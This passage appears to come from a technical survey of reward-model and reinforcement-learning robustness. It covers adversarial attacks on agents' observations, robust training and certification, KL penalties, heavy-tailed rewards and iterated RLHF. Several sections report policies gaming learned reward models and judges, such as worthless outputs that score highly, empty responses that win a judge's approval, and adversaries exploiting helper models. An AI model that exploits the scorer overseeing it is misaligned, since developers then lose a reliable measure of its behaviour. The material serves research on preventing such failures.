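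REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which Pathmanathan and Huang expect to influence training most. It keeps a rewritten good answer only if the reward model scores that answer below the original bad one, and a rewritten bad answer only if the model scores it above the original good one. REFORM then adds the corrected pairs to the original data and retrains the model.

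Each selected pair can supply two new ones, so selecting 5% of the pairs enlarges the dataset by about 10%. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while RRM used 340,296. The increase equals two new pairs for every selected one, which is surprising if the filter removed any.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the repaired models on responses with extra padding, and with harmful words capitalised, repeated or misspelt. REFORM had not trained on any of these edits. On average, accuracy fell less with REFORM than with standard training or RRM, though not for capitalisation. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report an average improvement in robustness of 35–45%. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, these losses could be due to chance.

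These edits test generalisation to new kinds of shift, which Adv-RM's repeated attacks do not. But another language model wrote the edits without seeing the reward model's scores, and the main experiments do not rerun the guided search on the repaired model. These experiments therefore do not measure how often a new attack succeeds after the repair.

### Keeping several hypotheses and asking

Every method described so far produces one reward model, and developers have to hope that it learned the intended feature. They can instead train several functions that fit the labelled data in different ways, then ask people which is right.

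In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn do this with DivDis, which puts several output layers on one network. All of them must fit the labelled data. On unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, training minimises the *mutual information* between their predictions $u$ and $v$:

$$I=\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

This is zero when one layer's prediction gives no information about the other's. Maximising disagreement would be simpler, but one layer could then reverse the other's answers. If two independent layers each answer yes half the time, they disagree on half the inputs. An ordinary ensemble relies on random seeds to produce such differences.

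The developer then asks for labels where the layers disagree. Suppose one layer of a reward model has learned quality and another has learned length. One correct label comparing a short, good answer with a long, empty one would show which layer learned quality, but Yang and colleagues put the noise in human preference data at 20–30%. If each label independently has a 25% chance of being wrong, a majority of nine labels picks the right layer 95% of the time.

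Armstrong and colleagues apply a related idea, *concept extrapolation*, to CoinRun. Their agent keeps different reward functions that fit the training levels, such as reaching the coin and reaching the wall, and uses unlabelled new levels to tell them apart. Without any reward information from those levels, it got the coin more often than the standard agent. But if the agent can't ask which goal is intended, it needs a built-in rule for choosing, and a rule that suits CoinRun may not suit another task.

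Both approaches need unlabelled inputs in which the competing features do not always occur together. If the coin is at the wall in every new level too, the hypotheses will make the same predictions. DivDis was also designed for classification, and its original experiments did not train a policy against the selected function. A developer using it for a reward model would need to repeat the process as the policy changes, because hypotheses that gave the same results on earlier responses can differ on new ones.

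| Method | Extra cost | Failure addressed | Evidence and attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM and CROME | More training pairs, eight times as many in one RRM comparison; CROME also needs edited answers | Credit for length and format | RRM: better benchmark accuracy and policies; no search for new failures |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | Almost none | Outlying scores on new text | Better on new prompts and response sources; easy pairs got worse; policy training, but no direct attack |
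| GRM | A text-generation loss | Distorted hidden states; scarce data | Better on unfamiliar pairs; mixed results in policy tests on new prompts |
| SMORM | Attribute ratings | Missing distinctions in quality | Gold score rose on new prompts with best-of-$n$ and PPO; no direct attack |
| Adv-RM | About three times the compute | High scores for bad, unusual text | Fresh attacks by the same method failed; policy training stayed sound 2–3 times longer |
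| REFORM | Guided search and about 10% more pairs | Underrated good answers and overrated bad ones | Better on average under four new edits; no fresh search in the main experiments |
| DivDis | Extra output layers, unlabelled inputs and a few labels | Several functions fitting the same data | Classification experiments; no policy trained against the result |

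## Worst-case training and guarantees for control agents

A control agent, such as a walking robot or a game-playing program, chooses actions using a critic's values or a policy that a critic helped train. More can go wrong for it than for a reward model that reads text, because its sensors, motors and surroundings can all change, and one bad action can lead to states missing from the critic's training data. Developers can train the agent against the worst change within stated limits. For some changes, they can also prove that the chosen action will stay the same.

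### Which part of the task changes

Calling an agent "robust" means little until the developer specifies the change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trace every shift to one or more of five components:

| Component | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Initial state | The robot starts in a room with a different layout |
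| Observation | A camera moves or a sensor becomes noisy |
| Policy implementation | Lower numerical precision alters the network's actions |
| Dynamics | The floor becomes slippery or a motor weakens |
| Reward | The task starts to award points differently |

A full specification also includes whether the change happens between training and use, during ongoing interaction, or both. Noise added to a motor command counts as a change in dynamics here, because the policy still issues the same command. The taxonomy is narrower than the usual meaning of distribution shift because it excludes a policy's own drift into new states.

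A developer who monitors only observations can miss a shift. Suppose an agent starts on the left of a room 70% of the time and on the right otherwise, and its camera works correctly. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, and a new camera mirrors the image. The agent still sees "left" at the start 70% of the time, although both the distribution of starting positions and the camera have changed.

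Agents can react very differently to noise in different components, such as observations and actions. Wibowo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a PPO agent controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the agent's observations cut its return from 5,751 to 901, while adding the same noise to its actions cut it to 3,790. The same noise level may not be equally severe in both components, but testing only the actions would have missed the larger loss.

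The best method can also depend on the type of shift. On tasks for a simulated robotic hand, two methods for learning from images, PIE-G and SGQN, both succeeded a little under 90% of the time in training conditions. PIE-G did better under large colour changes, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 32% for SGQN, but SGQN did better under large camera changes, with 51% compared with 16%.

### Small changes to what the agent sees

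Research on attacks against these agents began with observations. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that played four Atari video games. For each input $x$, they computed the gradient of a loss $J$ that rises as the agent's preferred action becomes less likely. They then moved every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

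$$\hat x = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

The network's input was four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. If the loss has a gradient of size 0.05 with respect to every number, changing each by 0.001 in the worst direction raises the loss by about 1.4. Random noise is a poor substitute for such an attack because changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move the loss by only 0.008.

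In many of the tests, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the agent's score by half or more. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which pick the action with the highest learned value, were more vulnerable than agents from two methods that train a policy directly. Perturbations computed on one agent also worked on others, though less well, so the attacker did not always need the target's weights. Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) independently found that small perturbations easily fool such agents.

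These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since both the agents and the one-step attack were early examples. Storing an image with the usual 256 brightness levels also erases a change of 0.001, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers entering the network rather than the stored image.

### Planning for the worst transition

An ordinary critic assumes that the world will behave as it did in training. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the developer instead specifies an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal P$ of possible transition models, and each Bellman backup uses the model that gives the lowest value:

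$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Suppose a robot can reach its charger by a ramp or by a longer, flat route, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Reaching the charger is worth 10 and falling is worth 0. Taking the ramp gives a reward of $-1$, and the robot climbs it with probability 0.9 when dry and 0.6 when wet. Taking the flat route gives a reward of $-2$ and always succeeds.

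| Action | Dry ramp | Wet ramp | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Take the ramp | $-1+0.9\times 9=7.1$ | $-1+0.9\times 6=4.4$ | 4.4 |
| Take the flat route | $-2+0.9\times 10=7.0$ | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A critic based only on the dry ramp assigns a higher value to the ramp, while the robust critic assigns a higher value to the flat route. Compared with taking the ramp, the flat route loses 0.1 if the ramp is dry and gains 2.6 if it is wet.

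The backup is easy to compute only if the worst model can be chosen separately for each state and action, a property called *rectangularity*. Without it, the problem can be NP-hard, as Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) note in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*. But choosing the worst model separately can make the agent too cautious. For example, a wind that slows a robot on its way out would help it on the way back, yet a rectangular set can include a headwind in both directions.

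The uncertainty set may also omit important accidents. Ghosh and colleagues limit the set to next states that the training environment can produce, because an agent that learns only in that environment can't observe any others. The method therefore protects against known outcomes becoming more likely, but not against new ones. If the robot could never fall in training, for example, the worst case includes no falls.

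*Domain randomisation* is a simpler alternative that varies physical properties such as friction and mass between training episodes. It usually optimises the average result instead of the worst. If the ramp is wet in 3% of training episodes, its average value is 7.02, and the agent still takes it.

### Acting on a false observation

An attack on a sensor changes what the agent observes but not the true state of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model such attacks as a *state-adversarial* decision process. When the true state is $s$, the agent sees some $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$ of nearby states. It chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the environment responds to that action based on $s$.

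Accurate values don't solve this problem. The follow-up study *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent in a small grid that uses an exact table of values instead of a neural network. The adversary can repeatedly send the agent into a trap just by making it believe it is in a neighbouring square, because the best action for one square can be disastrous in the next.

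The best policy may even need to act at random. If an adversary can make two states look like each other, an agent that always picks the right action for the state it appears to be in will be wrong in both, while an agent that acts at random will sometimes be right. The 2020 paper proves that in some of these problems, no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state.

It also proves a limit on the damage. If the probabilities of the agent's actions differ by at most $d$, in total variation distance, between any true state and any observation the adversary may show in its place, the loss in value is at most

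$$2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)R_{\max}\,d$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the factor in front of $d$ is 19,802. Guaranteeing a loss below 10 would require $d$ to stay below about 0.0005, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to keep the policy stable than as a practical guarantee.

For a DQN, Zhang and colleagues encourage stability with an extra loss for each training state:

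$$\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\;-c\Bigr\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the true state, and $c$ is a small margin. Suppose steering left has a value of 5 and steering right has 4, but for some nearby observation left has 4.4 and right has 4.7. The loss for that observation is 0.3. Training lowers the loss until left leads by at least $c$ throughout the neighbourhood. For policies that output continuous actions, the penalty instead limits how far the average action can move when the observation changes.

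Computing this loss requires finding the worst nearby observation. Gradient steps find a bad one but may miss the worst one. *Convex relaxation* replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds, which gives an upper limit on the loss over the whole neighbourhood.

The table shows average Atari scores before and after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 1/255. The adversarially trained agents saw attacked images in half of their training frames, and the regularised agents used gradient steps.

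| Game | Ordinary DQN | Adversarial training | Regularised DQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 | 10.1 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 → 0.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 |

Adding attacked images to the training data made the agents worse in ordinary play and did not protect them from attacks. The regulariser protected them well in these three games, with almost no loss in ordinary play.

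### Training with a learned adversary

A stability penalty discourages all changes in action, even those that hardly affect the return. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can look for the changes that reduce the return most over a whole episode. If the agent's policy is fixed, training the adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which its action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The adversary doesn't need access to the agent's weights or gradients.

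The 2021 study introduced *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), which switches between two steps:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary to lower its return.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent to raise its return.

A single false observation may look normal, but a sequence of observations can reveal that something is wrong, so the researchers also gave the agent a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations and actions. In the table, the first number is the return without an attack and the second is the return under the strongest of six kinds of attack.

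| Task | PPO | Stability penalty | ATLA with memory | ATLA, memory and penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

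The combination withstood attacks best on all four tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 numbers in its observation, ATLA alone gave little protection, so most of the robustness came from the penalty. For each entry, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness, which guards against a lucky training run.

The choice of attack strongly affects such results. An older attack, which uses a critic to find observations that lead to low-value actions, lowered the ordinary HalfCheetah agent's return only from 7,117 to 5,761. The learned adversary made the agent run backwards, reducing its return to −660. A critic-based attack may fail because a poor critic misdirects it, rather than because the agent is robust.

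### The cost in ordinary performance

When there is no attack, the combined method's return is 13% lower than PPO's on HalfCheetah, 14% lower on Walker2d and 6% lower on Ant, but slightly higher on Hopper. With the stability penalty alone, the return on HalfCheetah is 49% lower than PPO's.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $p$ of HalfCheetah episodes includes the strongest attack and the rest include none, the combined method has the higher average return once

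$$6{,}157(1-p)+4{,}806p > 7{,}117(1-p)-660p$$

which happens when $p$ exceeds about 15%. For the penalty alone, the threshold is 49%. If one bad episode could injure someone, average return is the wrong criterion, and a much rarer attack could justify the cost.

Robust training doesn't always lower performance in the absence of an attack. On a simulated humanoid whose observations contain 376 numbers, the 2020 study's stability penalty raised PPO's return without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty can help with tasks that are hard to learn even without attacks.

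### What robust training does to the values

An agent can choose its actions more reliably while its critic becomes less accurate. Ezgi Korkmaz found that adversarial training can make Q-values less accurate, particularly for actions other than the best one. The DQN regulariser could cause this because it rewards a stable lead for the best action, and lowering the values of all the other actions can easily create that lead, even if those values were correct.

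It is reasonable to treat such errors as harmless in a finished agent that only takes the top action, but not if a planner compares the alternatives, a monitor uses the values to estimate risk, or a later training run starts from the same critic.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training where the adversary disturbs the agent's body or surroundings. According to the paper, these disturbances make paired critics disagree more, which biases the targets downwards when training uses the lower of the two values. For example, if the true value is 8 and the critics output 10 and 6, their mean is right but the target uses 6.

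Their method adds a penalty on disagreement:

$$\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two values, $S$ is their typical size and $\delta$ is a small constant. With $S=8$, the example gives a penalty of about 0.5. Like disagreement in an ensemble, the penalty misses errors that the critics share, so a developer still needs to check them against actual returns, both with and without the adversary.

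Wu and colleagues also reduce the adversary's reward when the agent is already unstable, for instance when a walking robot's torso is low. This gives the adversary less incentive to keep pushing a robot that is about to fall. An unrestricted adversary may knock the robot over so often that it rarely experiences good walking and learns little.

### Certifying an action

A *certificate* proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the agent's action, whereas testing can show only that known attacks fail. CROP, a certification method for reinforcement learning, obtains certificates by smoothing the Q-values. It averages each action's Q-value over many copies of the observation, each with random normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, and the agent takes the action with the highest average.

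Averaging over noise limits how fast the values can change. Suppose the Q-values always lie between two known limits, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the highest and second-highest smoothed values, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the observation moves by a distance $R$, then $\Phi^{-1}$ of each smoothed value changes by at most $R/\sigma$. In the worst case the best value falls by this amount and the second-best rises by it, so the action cannot change while

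$$\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2) > \frac{2R}{\sigma}$$

Suppose Q-values range from 0 to 10, and the smoothed values are 8 for steering left and 4 for steering right. Rescaling these to between 0 and 1 gives 0.8 and 0.4, and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 0.84 and −0.25, a gap of 1.09. With $\sigma=0.1$, the action is safe for any $R$ below about 0.055. In practice, the developer has to estimate the smoothed values from a sample of noisy copies. With 1,000 copies, a standard 95% confidence bound reduces the limit on $R$ to about 0.042.

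This radius is small for images. Changing all 28,224 numbers in the Atari input by 0.001 moves the input a distance of 0.168, so the certificate would not cover even the 2017 attack. If the smoothed values stayed the same, covering that attack would take about three times as much noise, but more noise hides details the agent needs and usually brings the values closer together.

Convex relaxation can provide certificates without noise. If the value of steering left stays between 4.2 and 5.8 for all allowed observations, and the value of steering right stays between 3.1 and 4.0, the agent always steers left. If the ranges overlap, the method can't certify the action, even when no attack could change it. The regularised DQN in the Pong test kept its perfect score under attack, yet the method certified none of its actions.

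A certificate does not show that the action is good, because a critic that assigns the wrong action a much higher value than the alternatives can have a large certified radius. The guarantee also covers only the type and size of change used in the calculation, so a certificate for changes in observations does not apply to slippery floors or delayed motors.

Certifying most actions does not guarantee a good episode. If a method certifies 99% of the actions in a 1,000-step episode, an attacker might still change any of the remaining ten or so, and a single change can lead to states where nobody has computed a certificate. A guarantee about total return requires a separate calculation that includes those states.

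### How the methods compare

Researchers have mostly tested each method on the kind of shift it was designed for. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 robust algorithms with six standard ones across 273 perturbation settings. Its main comparison covers 20 of these algorithms and 220 settings, in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. For most methods, Chen and colleagues trained five agents per task and ran each for 20 episodes per setting.

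They convert the average return $\bar R$ on each task to a score:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

The reference returns $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the same for every method. On Hopper, they are the returns of a random policy (−20) and an expert (3,234), so a return of 1,607 scores 50. Shifts have four levels of severity. On Hopper, for example, gravity differs from normal by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe.

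Robust methods scored higher on average than standard methods at every level of shift, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups did worse as the shifts grew. Part of the lead comes from stronger underlying algorithms. The table separates the effect of the algorithms from that of the robust methods themselves, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

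| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changes the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
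| Offline, generates future states | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The last group does best against the average standard method, but its three methods all build on implicit Q-learning, which is already strong. Their gain over implicit Q-learning itself is small and could be zero. The first column covers only one to three methods per row because some methods have no matching base algorithm.

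The online gains should also be treated with caution. ATLA trained for about 5 million steps and its PPO baseline for 2 million, so longer training may explain part of the improvement. On the walking tasks, domain randomisation varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% in training, so training already covered the mildest test settings.

A method's intended use did not reliably predict where it did best. Among the online methods, domain randomisation, which targets dynamics, performed best on both dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA with the stability penalty, which targets observations, performed best on both observations and altered actions. The best offline method varied with the source of shift.

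Combined shifts were even harder. Chen and colleagues tested RORL, the strongest offline method, and ATLA with the penalty under simultaneous changes modelled on real robot projects. Both fell below half their normal scores. On Hopper, delays alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over.

An agent can also score highly on a task while behaving unsafely. In a test where a simulated robot arm opened a drawer, domain randomisation and a method called SPiDR both succeeded 99.6% of the time. SPiDR adds a safety penalty where simulations with different physical properties give different predictions of what will happen next. It kept the strain on the arm's joints within the limit in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation did so in none.

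## Limiting optimisation, monitoring and repair in use

Training makes a value function more robust but does not remove all its errors. A developer can also limit how strongly the system optimises for the function's score, update the function as the policy changes, and check the results against evidence that the optimiser never receives.

### What a KL penalty does to a rare error

RLHF limits the pressure with its KL penalty, whose weight, $\lambda$ in the earlier formula, is $\beta$ here. For one prompt and a starting policy $\pi_0$, training maximises

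$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Now define a candidate policy, with $Z$ chosen so that its probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

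The penalty therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output over the lower-scoring one by $e^{\text{score gap}/\beta}$. The language model in the earlier example writes a worthless output with probability 0.001. The reward model scores that output 10 and correctly scores every other output 5.

| $\beta$ | Chance of the overrated output | Average score | Average true quality | KL divergence, in nats |
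|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12.9% | 5.65 | 4.35 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 9.78 | 0.22 | 6.4 |

The chance passes one half at $\beta=0.72$. A developer who doesn't know the size of the error can't tell whether a setting of $\beta$ is above or below that value, which also differs between prompts.

A strong penalty also preserves the starting policy's faults. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a model that answers a political question with a slanted response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Even with correct scores, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ gives the neutral response only 23% of the time.

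### Stopping early

Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged. The developer saves the policy at intervals, measures each copy's gold score and keeps the copy with the highest score.

A sudden collapse, like that of the tabular policy trained on the overrated example without a KL penalty, can happen between two measurements. If each ordinary output is rare, the overrated output's probability $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. If $p$ takes 1,000 steps to reach 50%, it is still only 1% after about 890 steps, but later rises from 10% to 90% in about 26 steps. A team that measures every 50 steps would find an average quality of 4.9 at step 950, 2.5 at step 1,000 and 0.1 at step 1,050. The learned score jumps at the same time, so an unusually fast rise in that score is a good reason to pause and measure quality.

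### Bounded and reshaped rewards

If every score lies between 0 and $B$, the optimal policy can't move more than $B/\beta$ nats from the starting policy. The starting policy has no penalty, and the optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective, so its penalty can't exceed its gain in score, which is at most $B$. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this order and use $B$ to control how far the policy moves.

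Developers can also squash scores smoothly. Passing $r-5$ through the sigmoid function gives ordinary outputs 0.5 and the overrated one 0.993. At $\beta=1$, this reduces the overrated output's probability from 12.9% to 0.16%. But lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 to speed up improvement raises it to 95%, because the probability depends on the score gap divided by $\beta$. Squashing also shrinks real differences, so a response that deserves a 10 scores barely more than one that deserves an 8.

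Wang and colleagues prove that, within the bound, the best reward for the user is a threshold reward, which gives $B$ to responses that score above the resulting policy's average value and 0 to the rest. This counteracts a biased starting policy, but the proof assumes that the learned score is the user's true utility. In the overrated example with $\beta=1$, a threshold reward raises the worthless output's probability to 96% when $B=10$ and to 0.7% when $B=2$. Safety here depends on the choice of $B$, since the threshold itself amplifies the scorer's errors.

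### Best-of-n with a penalty

In ordinary best-of-$n$, the sample size sets both how many good responses the search finds and how hard it selects on errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It penalises $(C-1)/2$, where $C$ is the average coverage ratio under the new policy, and the optimum is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\Bigl\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\nu}{\beta}\Bigr\}$$

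where $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An output's weight grows in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the starting policy, score them, and find the $\nu$ that makes their average weight 1.
2. Go through a set of responses one at a time, accepting each with probability $(r-\nu)/(R_{\max}-\nu)$, or zero if that is negative. Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.
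3. Return the first response accepted. If there is none, return one more sample.

In the overrated example with $\beta=1$, $\nu$ is 4.005. The procedure accepts an ordinary response 17% of the time and always accepts the worthless one, but it returns the worthless one only 0.6% of the time, however large $N$ becomes, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. The procedure can still fail if $\beta$ is too small. At $\beta=0.01$, it returns the worthless response half the time. If the score of 10 were correct, the procedure with $\beta=1$ would rarely return an excellent response.

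With the best $\beta$, the method's worst-case loss matches Huang and colleagues' general lower bound up to a constant factor. That $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which the developer usually doesn't know.

In their experiments, the penalised method had a clear benefit mainly when the reward model was poor. On grade-school mathematics with 8,192 responses per problem, best-of-$n$ using the smallest reward model ended 5.6% below the starting policy's accuracy, while the penalised method ended 0.9% above it. With the largest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-$n$ and 12.4% for the penalised method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and $\beta$ was tuned but $n$ was not.

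### When a small KL divergence allows a huge score

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL limit can fail completely when the score has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. A policy can then shift a tiny amount of probability onto responses with enormous scores and otherwise barely change.

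Suppose the chance that a response scores above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, for $t$ of at least 1. A policy that raises this chance to $10/t$ gains about 15 points on average. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would gain about 10 points. The table gives the divergence from the starting policy in nats.

| Cut-off $t$ | Responses above it, new policy | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
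|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With the heavy tail, a higher cut-off lets the policy make the same gain in score while changing almost nothing about how it responds. If the extreme scores come from error, true quality hardly changes, because the policy writes the same responses as before at least 99% of the time.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both become very large when the penalty weight is fixed. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target.

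They also looked for heavy-tailed scores in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would help a policy under a KL penalty. Writing the best sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. TOMPA's gibberish scored far higher, but it is extremely improbable under an ordinary policy. Infinite score inflation therefore seems unlikely with reward models like these. It is more plausible where rewards are naturally heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, but clipping those rewards would teach an agent to ignore its largest losses.

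Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens if quality is unbounded, both quality and error have light tails, and the two are independent. Independence is the doubtful condition. Suppose quality is normal with standard deviation 1, the error has standard deviation 2 for responses of quality between −1 and 1, and the score is exact for all others. The score is then right on average at every level of quality. But a response that earns an 8 honestly is about one in $10^{15}$, while a response of quality 1 gets there through a lucky error about once in 4,300. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields responses of quality close to 1. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but higher quality within the noisy range makes a high score easier to reach.)

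Other penalties handle heavy tails better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. The version in the table is $\ln C$, which is closely related to Huang and colleagues' penalty. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits score inflation for heavy-tailed rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-x^k}$ for some positive $k$. Such a limit still permits exploits that require little divergence and inflate the score by ordinary amounts, such as the empty responses that earned a false "yes" from a judge.

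### Collecting new labels and retraining

Developers can use a penalty to keep the policy near the old data, or they can collect new data on the current policy's outputs. In *iterated RLHF*, the current policy generates pairs of responses, annotators compare them, and the developer retrains the reward model before optimising again.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. Each round collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model instead of human annotators. The reward models had 70 and 160 million parameters and the policy had 410 million, far fewer than commercial systems have.

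Overoptimisation decreased with each round but remained after four, and for most variants the gains diminished after three. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample, probably because the older comparisons keep the new model from repeating errors that earlier rounds corrected. Restarting the policy from its original version each time was robust but somewhat limited how far it could be optimised. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so improving the reward model does not automatically correct a policy trained on a worse one.

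Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as widespread in industry but do not say how often developers usually repeat it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, each with new post-training. It does not state how often OpenAI collected new comparisons or retrained its reward models. Elapsed time may be the wrong basis for deciding when to relabel. One of Lyu and colleagues' policies began exploiting its judge at step 60 of a 300-step run, so labels collected after the run would have come too late. A developer can instead relabel whenever the policy has moved a set distance or the gold and learned scores begin to diverge.

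### Is frequent updating enough?

FAR.AI, a research non-profit whose staff worked on the Go attacks, argues that models will still need to be robust even if they can be updated. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that most alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main one. If the main model learns from the helper's score, its training objective rewards exploiting the helper. The optimiser doesn't need to be sophisticated. A randomly initialised adversary was decisively beating an undefended KataGo after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received. People can correct the helper during training, but the main model may exploit it faster than they can respond, or learn to fool people too.

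The reply is that a reward model only has to be right about the current policy's responses, and only for long enough to improve that policy a little. New labels then correct whatever errors the policy has started to exploit. On this view, poor robustness only means that training needs more labels, and an old reward model that would still give gibberish a high score harms nobody, because the final product is the policy.

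Whether repair is practical depends mainly on how many more labels it needs. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 exploitable errors. If each round of labels removes half of those remaining, ten rounds leave about one. If each round removes only one error, the developer needs 1,000 rounds and might as well have people reward the policy directly. Optimists expect larger models to generalise better from each correction, but results from Go give grounds for doubt. According to *Beyond the Board*, each defended version of KataGo resisted the latest adversary and all earlier ones, but still lost to new ones.

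The Go result does not settle whether updating a reward model works in RLHF. The Go attacker trained against a finished victim, whereas an RLHF developer can act last by labelling the final policy's responses and declining to train further. The case for updating is therefore fairly strong for a reward model used only in training, but weak for a judge or filter that stays in service, because outsiders can study each version for as long as it runs.

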